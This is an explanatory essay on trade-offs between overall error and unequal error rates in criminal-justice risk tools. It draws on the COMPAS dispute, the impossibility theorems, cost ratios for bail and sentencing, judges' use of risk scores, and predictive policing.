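# Weighing unequal error rates against overall error in fair classification

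## Overall error, unequal error rates, and why they conflict

Courts in the United States widely use statistical tools that estimate how likely a person is to commit a crime. From facts such as age and criminal record, such a tool produces a risk score, an estimate of the probability of some outcome, such as a new arrest within two years. A judge deciding on bail must either release the defendant or keep him or her in jail, so the score is commonly reduced to two classes by a threshold. People whose scores reach the threshold are flagged, meaning classed as high risk, and everyone else is classed as low risk. The model that produces the scores, together with a threshold, is a classifier.

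In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) use a two-by-two table of predictions against outcomes, and derive most of their measures of accuracy and fairness from its four counts. True positives are people flagged as high risk who do offend, and true negatives are people rated low risk who do not. False positives are people flagged as high risk who would not have offended, and false negatives are people rated low risk who do offend. Overall error is the sum of false positives and false negatives across the whole population, counted equally unless someone weights them differently.

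Overall error does not measure how mistakes are distributed across groups, so analysts also compute two rates for each group. The false positive rate is the share flagged among those who would not have offended. The false negative rate is the share rated low risk among those who do offend. An error-rate gap is a difference between two groups in either rate. The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs. Calibration means that people with the same score have the same outcome rate regardless of group, so Black and white defendants with a score of 60% offend at the same rate.

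### The dispute over COMPAS

Much of the present argument goes back to May 2016, when ProPublica, an American news organisation, published an analysis of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool made by Northpointe. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported that the tool was wrong about Black and white defendants roughly equally often, but that the kinds of mistakes differed. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained scores for people assessed before trial in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to court records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, though arrest is an imperfect stand-in for crime. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated a score of 5 or more (the tool's medium and high bands) as a flag.

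| Broward County | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |
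| Overall error | 36% | 33% |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged as higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk.

Northpointe replied that its scores were equally predictive for both races, meaning that defendants with the same rating reoffended at about the same rate. Independent checks on the same data largely support this. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp found that 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants in the low band were arrested again, compared with 53% and 56% in the medium band and 73% and 75% in the high band. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) reported figures of 60% and 61% for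 defendants with a score of 7.

ProPublica and Northpointe used different denominators. A judge who sees a score wants to know how often people with that score reoffend, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know how likely the tool is to flag someone like him. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman as saying that a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. ProPublica mixed up the denominators in the same article when it described 45% of higher-risk Black defendants as misclassified. That figure is 805 out of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest. Out of the 2,174 Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged, 805 is 37%, which is slightly lower than the corresponding 41% for white defendants.

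Flores and colleagues also objected, among other things, that the reporters had combined the medium and high bands. But the gap remained when ProPublica counted only the high band as a flag. Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as white ones to be flagged. Differences in criminal history do not fully explain the gap either. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times higher for Black defendants, and still 1.7 times higher after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

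### Two groups with exactly correct scores

A gap like this can arise even when the scores are exactly right. In an invented example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and everyone has one of four levels of risk. Each score matches the actual rate of offending in both groups, so 30% of the people who score 30% will offend.

| Risk score | Group A: people | Would offend | Group B: people | Would offend | Threshold of 50% |
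|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 | low risk |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 300 | 90 | low risk |
| 60% | 400 | 240 | 200 | 120 | flagged |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 100 | 80 | flagged |
| Total | 1,000 | 550 | 1,000 | 330 | |

The starting policy flags everyone at 50% or above. In group A, it flags 700 people, of whom 480 would offend and 220 would not. Of the 300 people left unflagged, 70 would offend. The false positive rate is therefore 220 out of the 450 who would not offend, and the false negative rate is 70 out of the 550 who would. The same steps give the rates for group B.

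| Starting policy | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 220 | 100 | 320 |
| False negatives | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| All errors | 290 | 230 | 520 |
| False positive rate | 48.9% | 14.9% | |
| False negative rate | 12.7% | 39.4% | |
| Share of flagged people who would offend | 68.6% | 66.7% | |

If every mistake counts the same, flagging everyone whose risk is above 50% makes 520 errors, and no other rule using these scores makes fewer. Flagging a person whose risk is 60% has a 40% chance of being a mistake, and leaving that person alone has a 60% chance, so flagging is the less likely mistake only when the risk is above 50%. Lowering the threshold to 30% would raise the total to 720 errors, and raising it to 80% would give 640. The 50% threshold treats people with the same risk alike, but it flags nearly half of the harmless people in group A and about one in seven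 of those in group B.

Exact scores are a stronger assumption than calibration. Suppose the tool gave all 1,000 members of group B the same score of 33%, their average. The scores would still be calibrated, but with a 50% threshold the classifier would flag nobody in group B, not even the 100 people whose real risk is 80%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use a similar case to show how an official could deliberately favour one group while applying a single threshold to calibrated scores.

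### Why the rates cannot all match

The gap between A and B follows from a piece of arithmetic that holds for any classifier and any group. Chouldechova writes it as

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In this formula, p is the group's base rate, FPR and FNR are its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who offend. The first factor is the odds of offending in the group, the second is the number of false positives per true positive, and the third is the share of offenders the classifier catches. For group A, p is 0.55, PPV is 480/700 and FNR is 70/550, so the three factors are 1.222, 0.458 and 0.873. Their product is 0.489, which matches the false positive rate of 48.9% in the table.

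Suppose a classifier had the same predictive value and false negative rate for group B as for group A. Group B's base rate is only 33%, which makes the first factor 0.493, so its false positive rate would have to be 19.7%, compared with 48.9% for group A. In general, when base rates differ, a classifier can match two groups on any two of these three measures but not on all three, unless it produces no false positives.

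The base rates in the Broward data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Both are probably too high, because ProPublica made a mistake in assembling the data. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the two-year recidivism rate for the whole dataset from 45.1% to 36.2%, and finds that the correction has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. The identity still applies as long as the two groups' base rates differ.

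Chouldechova considers which kind of equality to give up. Keeping predictive value equal while lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants would mean missing around 70% of Black reoffenders, compared with 28% under the original scores. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let predictive value differ by setting a different threshold for each group. Berk and colleagues start from equal error rates instead, using a hypothetical parole classifier whose false positive and false negative rates are both 40% for women and men. Half the women and two thirds of the men fail on parole. Because of that difference alone, a prediction of failure is wrong for 40% of the women who receive it but only 25% of the men, and a prediction of success is wrong for 40% of the women and 57% of the men. A parole board would therefore be wrong to read the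 same prediction in the same way for both sexes, even though the error rates are equal.

A second result concerns the scores themselves, before anyone picks a threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated within each group, in the strict sense that 60% of the people with a score of 60% have the outcome. The second is that people who go on to offend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not offend also have the same average score in both groups. The paper proves that all three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect, with every person known for certain to be an offender or not. The result covers human judgement as well as algorithms. Scores that nearly meet all three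 conditions similarly require base rates that are nearly equal or prediction that is nearly perfect.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a compact version of the proof. With calibrated scores, a group's average score equals its base rate. That average is also a weighted average of the offenders' mean score and everyone else's, with the base rate as the weight on offenders. Suppose both of those means are the same in two groups with different base rates. The difference between the groups' overall averages is then the difference in base rates multiplied by the gap between the two means. Calibration also makes it equal to the difference in base rates itself, so the gap must be exactly 1, which requires all offenders to score 100% and everyone else 0%. Groups A and B are far from this. Offenders average 65% in A and 51% in B, while everyone else averages 43% in A and 24%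 in B.

Two groups' calibrated scores could happen to be distributed so that both error rates match at one particular threshold, although popular summaries sometimes imply that this is impossible. The people flagged in one group would then be riskier on average than those flagged in the other. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge the possibility but consider it unlikely in practice, which seems right, since there is no reason to expect the distributions to align this way.

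ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that four groups of scholars had separately reached the same basic conclusion in 2016. Kleinberg told the reporters that his team had initially hoped to fix the problem. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) do not regard the theorems as bad news. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, they argue that the theorems mainly reveal conflicts between criteria that were poor guides to fairness to begin with.

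### Equal base rates are not enough

Error rates can differ between groups even when base rates are equal, because they also depend on how risk is spread within each group. Two more groups, C and D, each have 1,000 people and a base rate of 45%. In group C, 500 people have a risk of 10% and 500 a risk of 80%. In group D, 500 have a risk of 30% and 500 a risk of 60%. A threshold of 50% flags the riskier half of each group. In C, it flags 100 of the 550 people who would not offend, a false positive rate of 18.2%. In D, it flags 200 of 550, or 36.4%. The false negative rates are 11.1% in C and 33.3% in D. Both rates are higher in D because its members' risks are closer together, which makes it harder to tell who will offend.

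Which group has the higher false positive rate depends on the threshold. At 70%, the classifier flags nobody in group D, so that group's false positive rate drops to zero, while group C's stays at 18.2%. Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss this as infra-marginality. A threshold is a decision about people at the margin, whose risk is just high enough to justify a flag. But an error rate averages over everybody on one side of the threshold, including people far from it, so it changes with the make-up of the group even when the threshold stays the same.

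This also shows that the equal-base-rate exception in the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues guarantees little. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy their three conditions, most simply by giving everyone the same score. For groups C and D that score would be 45%. The classifier would then flag nobody and miss all 900 offenders, whereas the exact scores led to 500 errors in total. Matsui Smola and Smola go further and prove that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair. If the data for two groups differ at all, the model fails some further criterion, whether or not the base rates are equal. Their theorem does not establish that anybody has reason to care about the failed criterion.

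In Broward County, both the level and the spread of risk differed between Black and white defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained their own model, without using race, to predict arrest for a violent crime. It ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did. The researchers then applied one threshold to everyone, set to detain 30% of defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent offence, this rule would have detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

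### Three separate questions

Arguments about whether a classifier like this is acceptable usually involve three questions, and people often treat the answer to one as settling the others.

How bad each kind of error is depends on what happens to individuals, such as a harmless person sitting in jail or a released person hurting someone, and not on which group they belong to. But a judgment about this can still change the gap between groups. Suppose a judge thinks wrongful detention is much the worse mistake and raises the threshold in the example to 80% for everyone. The false positive rates would fall to 13.3% in group A and 3.0% in group B, narrowing the gap between them from 34 percentage points to about 10. Total errors would rise from 520 to 640. The judge would have accepted the extra errors to avoid wrongful detentions, without giving any weight to equality between the groups.

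Chouldechova expresses the size of the gap in practical terms. If a flag adds a fixed penalty, the average extra penalty for harmless members of the group with the higher false positive rate is that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag meant 30 more days in jail, harmless people in group A would serve about ten more days on average than harmless people in group B. The count of false positives already includes all of those days, but whether their uneven distribution is a further wrong remains an open question. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who favours equal error rates, told ProPublica that without them one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. A person could accept that description and still doubt that distributing the burden evenly is worth additional mistakes.

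The third question is how many additional mistakes it would take to close the gap in error rates, which can be answered with data and arithmetic. The number depends on the scores, the groups and the methods available, and it varies from place to place. For Broward County, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that equal false positive rates would mean 7% more violent crime by released defendants. Two officials in different counties who care equally about the gap could reasonably choose different policies if closing it adds a handful of errors in one county and hundreds in the other.

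## Judging which errors do most harm in bail and sentencing

The harm from a classification error depends on what officials do to the people they flag. At a bail hearing, the judge is trying to prevent both new crimes and missed court dates, and a flag can mean jail before any conviction. At sentencing, the defendant has already been convicted, and a flag can mean prison instead of probation, or a longer term. Comparing the errors requires first listing who bears each one.

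| Decision | Who bears a false positive | Who bears a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Bail | The detainee, who loses liberty and perhaps a job, and comes under pressure to plead guilty; the family; the taxpayers who fund the jail | The victim of a crime that detention would have prevented; neighbours who become more fearful; the judge, who may take the blame |
| Sentencing | The convicted person, who serves time that prevents no crime, though he or she may deserve some of it; the family; taxpayers | The victim of a crime that a prison term would have prevented; the judge |

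Errors of the same type vary a good deal in how much harm they do. Russell (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, points out that a flag leading to mentoring or help with finding work does little harm to someone who was never going to reoffend, while a flag leading to detention can damage a person's schooling, work and health. The harm from false negatives varies at least as much. In the Broward County figures, a new arrest for a minor offence and one for a shooting each count as one false negative.

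Wrongly detaining someone is also harder to detect than wrongly releasing someone. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in 2018 for drug possession, a gun charge and two traffic violations. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can say whether detaining him was a mistake, because nobody could see how he would have behaved if released. If the judge had released him and he had then hurt someone, the mistake would have been public.

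### What pretrial detention does to defendants

Wrongful detention can harm defendants beyond the days they lose in jail. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, estimated these further effects by using differences between bail judges, because detained and released defendants differ in too many ways to compare directly. Courts assigned judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges detained more people than others. Similar defendants therefore had different chances of being detained depending on their judge, and the researchers could attribute later differences between them to detention.

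Detention made a conviction significantly more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. The researchers think people in jail are in a weaker position to bargain with prosecutors. Detention also reduced formal-sector employment and the receipt of government benefits tied to work and taxes. A harmless defendant can therefore leave jail with a criminal record and without a job. Kentucky's bail score, like most such tools, adds points for earlier convictions, so one false positive can make another more likely.

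The same research also suggests that detention has limited benefits. In an earlier version of the paper, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016) reported that detention reduced crime and missed court appearances before trial but had no detectable effect on future crime. The published version also finds no net effect on future crime. Detaining someone who would have offended protects potential victims for a few weeks or months, but it may not make them safer over the following years. These estimates apply to defendants whom a strict judge would detain and a lenient judge would release, so they are a poor guide to the small number whom almost every judge would detain.

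In *Research roundup* (2024), published by the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration, Nam-Sonenstein argues that jail increases later crime and worsens court attendance from the first day. That is hard to reconcile with Dobbie and colleagues' finding that detention reduces pretrial crime and missed appearances, and with the fact that people in jail cannot commit crimes outside it. The two claims may concern different people. Someone whom a court holds for two days and then releases is free for most of the time before trial, and may already have lost a job.

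### Desert at sentencing

Detention at bail can be justified only by what the defendant might do. A sentence also has to reflect what the defendant did, so how bad each error is differs between bail and sentencing.

Virginia's courts have used one risk score to shorten sentences and another to lengthen them. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes both. The first covers people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud, for whom the state's guidelines recommend jail or prison. Officials set a cut-off meant to identify the 25% with the lowest risk of a new felony conviction within three years, and recommend them for an alternative such as probation. The second covers people convicted of rape or sexual assault, and a high score raises the top of the guideline range by 50%, 100% or 300%.

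A defendant who is a false positive on the first score receives the sentence the guidelines already recommended for the crime. If the guidelines match what the defendant deserves, they have lost a reduction but served no undeserved time. A defendant who is a false positive on the second score can serve years beyond the ordinary maximum for a predicted crime that they would never have committed. Giving every false positive at sentencing the same weight would hide this difference.

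What a defendant deserves complicates false negatives too. Young people reoffend more than older people, and almost every risk tool gives age a large weight, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they regard the young as less culpable. Suppose a judge gives probation to a 19-year-old with a high risk score, who then steals a car. As a prediction, the judge's decision counts as a false negative, but the judge may have understood the risk and decided that prison was more than a 19-year-old deserved.

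Failing to flag people who will reoffend probably does more harm at sentencing than at bail. Stevenson and Doleac compared people just above and just below the cut-off for the first score and found that incarceration reduced reoffending, on balance, for up to seven years after the sentence. Their results show no sign of the offsetting effects that seem to cancel the benefits of pretrial detention.

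### Wrongful confinement as the worse error

English and American law has traditionally held that punishing the innocent is much worse than letting the guilty go. William Blackstone, an English jurist, wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". William Paley, an English clergyman and philosopher, objected in 1785 that a man who dies by a mistaken sentence may be thought of as falling for his country, since the fear of punishment protects everybody. The legal scholar Daniel Epps also criticised the ratio in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015), arguing that a rule favouring acquittal has wider effects on the justice system, some of which may harm innocent defendants too.

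Blackstone was writing about trials, where the question is whether someone has already committed a crime. His ratio gives extreme results when applied to predictions. In the invented groups A and B, the riskiest people have an 80% chance of offending. Detaining 100 of them would stop 80 offenders and wrongly confine 20 people. If each wrongful confinement counts as much as releasing ten offenders, the 20 outweigh the 80, and a court would have to release everyone in both groups.

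Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, looked for a ratio with some evidence behind it. They start from the legal doctrine that the state may detain a defendant when its interest in safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty, and infer that detention must at least prevent more harm than it causes. To compare the harms, they asked survey respondents to imagine both being jailed and being the victim of a crime. They asked, for example, how much time in jail would be as bad as being burgled, and whether respondents would rather spend a month in jail or be burgled. Researchers more commonly ask what people would pay to avoid a crime, but a rich person can pay more than a poor one to avoid the same harm, as an essay in Inquest explains.

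| Time in jail | Crime that the median respondent considered equally bad |
|---|---|
| One day | Burglary |
| Three days | Robbery |
| One month | Aggravated assault |

The answers were very consistent across race, gender and social class. People who had been in jail or been victims of crime also gave similar answers, so the results are less likely to reflect ignorance of what either experience is like.

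On these values, a month of detention is justified only if it prevents harm at least as serious as an aggravated assault. Stevenson and Mayson cite a study of COMPAS in which only 2.5% of the highest-risk defendants were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. At that rate, a court would have to jail forty of them for a month to prevent one such offence. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, so the true number is lower. But even if only a quarter of violent offences led to an arrest, the court would still impose ten months of jail for each offence prevented. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people whose detention would be justified by this standard.

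The conclusion is weakest for the gravest crimes. Murder victims cannot be asked how many days in jail would have been as bad, and a small risk of a killing could outweigh a lot of jail time. The survey also leaves out indirect effects such as public fear, lost family income and the expense of running a jail, although Stevenson and Mayson expect these on both sides of the comparison.

A different objection is that people under arrest deserve less concern than victims because they are at least partly responsible for the danger. Stevenson and Mayson admit that this intuition is strong and that ignoring it can seem unjust, but they think it is very hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. Almost 500,000 people were in American jails awaiting trial on any given day in 2017, and they think the most likely explanation for this number is that the system gives less weight to detainees'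 welfare than to potential victims' welfare.

This method counts the harm to everyone in jail, including the one person in forty who would have committed a violent offence. A count of false positives leaves that person out, so it understates the harm of detention if what happens to him in jail matters at all.

### Missed violence as the worse error

The opposite view focuses on the victim, who did nothing to create the danger and may suffer an irreversible injury. Richard Berk, the statistician and criminologist behind the previous section's parole example, built this view into a forecasting model for Philadelphia's probation and parole department. In *Forecasting Murder within a Population of Probationers and Parolees* (2009), Berk, Lawrence Sherman and others predicted which people under supervision would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. They gave missing one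 such person ten times the weight of a false alarm.

Counting a missed offender as ten times as bad as a false positive reverses Blackstone's ratio, and it would also reverse the result in groups A and B. Among 100 people with a 10% risk, flagging everyone would produce 90 false positives, and flagging nobody would miss 10 offenders. Those 10 missed offenders would count as 100 and outweigh the 90 false positives, so even the lowest-risk people in both groups would be flagged. Philadelphia's forecasts did not flag everyone because murder charges are rare, and most people's risk was far below 10%.

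Berk's ratio is easier to defend given what the two errors meant in Philadelphia. The people being assessed were already living in the community under supervision, and the forecasts were used to concentrate officers' attention and treatment on a small number of them. A false positive would therefore usually mean closer supervision and more appointments, while a false negative could mean a death. Stevenson and Mayson were comparing months in jail with a much broader category of violence, so somebody could consistently accept Berk's ratio for probation and reject it for bail.

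The main disagreement is about jail and serious violence, and the literature offers little help with it. In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) are confident that a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary further test. But for criminal justice, they weigh dangers to the community against stigma and wasted resources, and say that the balance seems inherently vague.

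Officials have personal reasons to fear false negatives. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than failing to release someone who would not have reoffended. Russell makes a similar point about institutions, whose officials have an incentive to intervene too much because unnecessary interventions spread many smaller harms over separate individuals, while one terrible crime affects a whole community at once. The cost ratio officials choose may therefore partly reflect the risk to their careers rather than harm to victims or defendants.

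Most justice systems never choose a ratio openly. Russell found that published evaluations of risk tools usually report a measure of overall accuracy. One evaluation of a tool for young offenders in Hennepin County, Minnesota, did not mention false positives or false negatives.

### When defendants and victims come from the same group

Berk and colleagues define a cost ratio as the number of one error divided by the number of the other. On that definition, COMPAS produced about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants in Broward County, and about 0.8 among white defendants. A single threshold for both groups can produce this difference by itself when risk differs between them, so the ratios don't establish that the tool gives less weight to wrongly flagging a Black defendant. The counts also don't measure the harm to crime victims.

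The false negative rate in Broward County was much higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. A higher rate benefits defendants because more of those who would offend stay free, but it leaves the people they hurt less protected. Most violent crime in the United States is between people of the same race, so many victims of the missed white offenders are white. White residents as a whole gain from the higher rate only if avoiding jail time matters more to them than the crimes they suffer, which the error rate doesn't measure.

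The answer also depends on which groups one compares. Berk and colleagues' parole example compares men and women. Much violence by men is against women, so a higher false negative rate for men would benefit men and make women less safe. Because the benefit and the harm would fall on different groups, the case for treating the rate as a privilege would be much stronger.

Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, proposes judging a policy by its total effect on a racial minority. The costs are the harms of detention, including those to families and neighbourhoods, and the benefits are the crimes against members of the minority that the policy prevents. A policy is objectionable if it leaves the group worse off overall. Huq includes the costs of detaining true positives, since a child loses a jailed father whether or not the father would have offended. About one in four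 Black children in the United States has a parent who goes to jail or prison at some point. Huq cites research that associates parental incarceration with a 49% rise in infant mortality among Black families and no comparable rise among white families.

Suppose we apply the method to groups A and B, and assume that all victims belong to the offender's group and that detention prevents the crime. Each crime does 100 units of harm and each detention does 50. Group A has 400 people with a 60% risk. Detaining them prevents 240 crimes, which would have done 24,000 units of harm, but does 20,000 units of harm itself, so group A gains 4,000. Now suppose each detention also does 15 units of harm to families and neighbours in group A, where many people are already in jail, and none in group B. Detaining the 400 people then does 26,000 units of harm, so group A loses 2,000. Group B still gains 2,000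 if its 200 people with the same risk are detained. On these numbers, a court should detain people with a 60% risk in group B and release those in group A.

Huq reaches the same result in general terms. For the most serious violent crimes, he expects detention's effects on families and neighbourhoods to be small compared with the harm of the crime, and recommends the same detention threshold for everyone. For lesser crimes, these effects may be as large as the direct costs and benefits, so he recommends a higher threshold for Black suspects. This would leave more Black offenders free, but Black people as a group would still be better off because the avoided detentions would have done more harm than the crimes.

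Huq acknowledges that some Black politicians and police chiefs once supported heavier policing of their own communities as a form of protection. If these leaders had been right about the effects of that policing, he writes, the same argument would have justified a lower threshold for Black suspects. He thinks the evidence has shown that they were wrong.

Adding up a group's harms and benefits also hides differences within it. The people jailed are mostly young men, while the people made safer include their neighbours of all ages. Huq concedes that the proportion of false positives may indicate how much harmless members of a group are burdened for the safety of the rest, and that this may matter morally, but he doubts that it measures racial equity. He adds that data on the harms and benefits of practices such as denying bail are scarce. But if Stevenson and Mayson's respondents are even roughly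 right, most pretrial detention does more harm than good to any group whose members are detained, and reducing detention generally would help Black defendants more than adjusting thresholds by race. Huq similarly suggests that reducing the total amount of coercion may need to come first.

### What judges did with the scores

Courts now routinely use risk scores. Stevenson and Doleac counted 28 states that used them at sentencing in 2019, and at least seven more where some counties did. The list in their *Online Appendix* (2023) includes Alabama, Colorado, Illinois and Oregon. A 2020 survey by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, found that every state used an algorithm somewhere in its criminal justice system. A judge makes the final decision in nearly all these places, so the errors people experience depend on the judge as well as the score.

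Virginia introduced its score for drug and property offenders statewide in July 2002, and judges responded to it. People who scored just low enough to be recommended for probation or another alternative were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people who just missed the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of those recommended for an alternative received one. Overall incarceration did not change from before the score, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The final version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), again found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

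By disregarding so many of these recommendations, judges confined people whom the tool had rated low risk. Most of them would have been harmless, since only 12 to 16% of nonviolent offenders had a new felony conviction within three years of their sentence. (Time in prison keeps that figure down, and many crimes do not lead to a conviction.)

Judges were more lenient toward young defendants than the score recommended. Introducing the score raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Had judges followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. Their leniency spared many young people who would not have reoffended, but it also left free some who did. Stevenson and Doleac think this helps explain why the score did not reduce crime. It also casts doubt on earlier forecasts, which may treat deliberate leniency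 as a prediction error. In one of these, a simulation by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and others, an algorithm for bail cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population.

Across Virginia, the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in sentencing, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. The gaps did widen in the courts where the score had most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient to a white defendant with a high score than to a Black defendant with the same score. If the score predicts equally well for both races, that leniency produces fewer false positives and more false negatives among white defendants.

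Judges can treat the races unequally even without a risk score. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) found that about two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City remained after they accounted for differences in the risk of misconduct.

Kentucky's experience suggests that judges' fears can affect bail decisions more than the information they have. The state's bail score adds up points for facts such as a pending case or a missed court date, and sorts defendants into low, moderate and high risk. Judges could already see these levels in early 2011. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges allowed release without money bail in only 32% of them. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants.

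*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares defendants just below the high-risk cutoff, who had a recommendation of leniency after the law took effect, with those just above it, who did not. It subtracts the difference between the two groups before the law. The recommendation itself raised the rate of release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points from a baseline of 16%, an increase of 30 to 40%. The lower estimate accounts for the fact that the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had previously ignored.

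Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could already see that these people were low risk, so the recommendation added no new information. The share of decisions that did not require money still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Her explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if something goes wrong. In Virginia, sentences for rape fell after the state introduced a score, even though the score could only authorise longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac suggest the same reason, that a low score may have protected judges from blame for being lenient.

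If this is right, a recommendation can reduce wrongful detention by correcting for the judge's fear of a visible mistake. In Kentucky the effect on actual detention was modest. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points but would have risen by 37 if judges had followed every recommendation. Albright's percentages look larger partly because they measure decisions about money bail, which some defendants could always pay and go home. The Intercept (2020) reported that even the early gains faded.

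The Intercept also described a 2019 study which found that Kentucky judges overrode the recommendation for moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. Individual judges could have treated Black and white defendants differently, or judges in counties with more Black residents could have followed the recommendations less often. In either case, the recommendations reduced wrongful detention less for Black defendants with moderate scores than for white defendants with the same scores.

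## Judging which errors do most harm in predictive policing

Police forecasts usually come earlier than those used for bail and sentencing, often before officers suspect anyone of a particular crime. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), a qualified defence of predictive policing, distinguishes place-based tools, which forecast where and when crime will happen, from person-based tools, which forecast who will commit a crime or become the victim of one.

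A typical place-based tool lays a grid over a city, predicts the number of crimes in each cell for the next day or shift, and flags the cells with the highest predictions for patrol. A false positive is a flagged cell where the predicted crime would not have happened, and a false negative is an unflagged cell where a crime does happen. The definitions used for bail also apply to forecasts of who will offend, some of which the EU now bans. If a tool forecasts victims, a false positive is a flagged person who would not have been harmed.

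| Forecast | Harm from a false positive | Harm from a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Residents and passers-by face stops and surveillance that prevent nothing | Residents go without a patrol that might have deterred a crime |
| Person, as offender | Police watch, visit or search someone harmless | Someone suffers a crime that police attention might have prevented |
| Person, as victim | Someone who was not in danger gets unneeded help, or unwanted police attention | Someone in danger gets no help |

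Flagging a place affects everyone there. Even when the forecast is right, nearly all the people officers see in the cell will be harmless, so counting cells understates how many people bear the burden.

Police departments also have a limited number of patrols. Suppose a department can cover 50 cells and wants to cover the 50 with the most crime. Each cell it flags wrongly leaves one of those 50 without a patrol, so false positives and false negatives rise and fall together. A judge can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, but this department would first have to change its number of patrols.

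### Patrols that prevent the predicted crime

Police send patrols to flagged places partly to deter crime, and successful deterrence makes a correct forecast look wrong. Suppose a tool flags 100 cells, and 40 of them would have had one violent crime each without a patrol. The other 60 are false positives. If patrols prevent 10 of those 40 crimes, an evaluator who compares the forecasts with the records will count 70 false positives.

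The size of this effect depends on how well patrols prevent crime, and field trials have had mixed results. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) summarises two of them. In Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones, with no sign that it had moved nearby. In Shreveport, Louisiana, researchers found no statistical evidence that crime fell in the places the tool had selected. A forecast that looked wrong in Pittsburgh could well have been a success, because patrols may have prevented the predicted crime, but this explanation is much less plausible in Shreveport.

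Extra patrols can prevent the crime that was forecast, which makes a correct forecast look like a false positive. An evaluator can avoid this by randomly choosing some flagged places to receive no extra patrols and checking the forecasts there, but that means deliberately withholding protection from places where the department expects crime. Forecasts about people have the same problem, since a programme that keeps someone from being shot also makes a correct forecast look like a false positive.

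### Enforcement and help

As with bail and sentencing, a false positive does far less harm if the flag leads to help than if it leads to enforcement. When it leads to help, the worse error is usually missing someone who needed it. Two projects in Chicago used similar police data for these different purposes.

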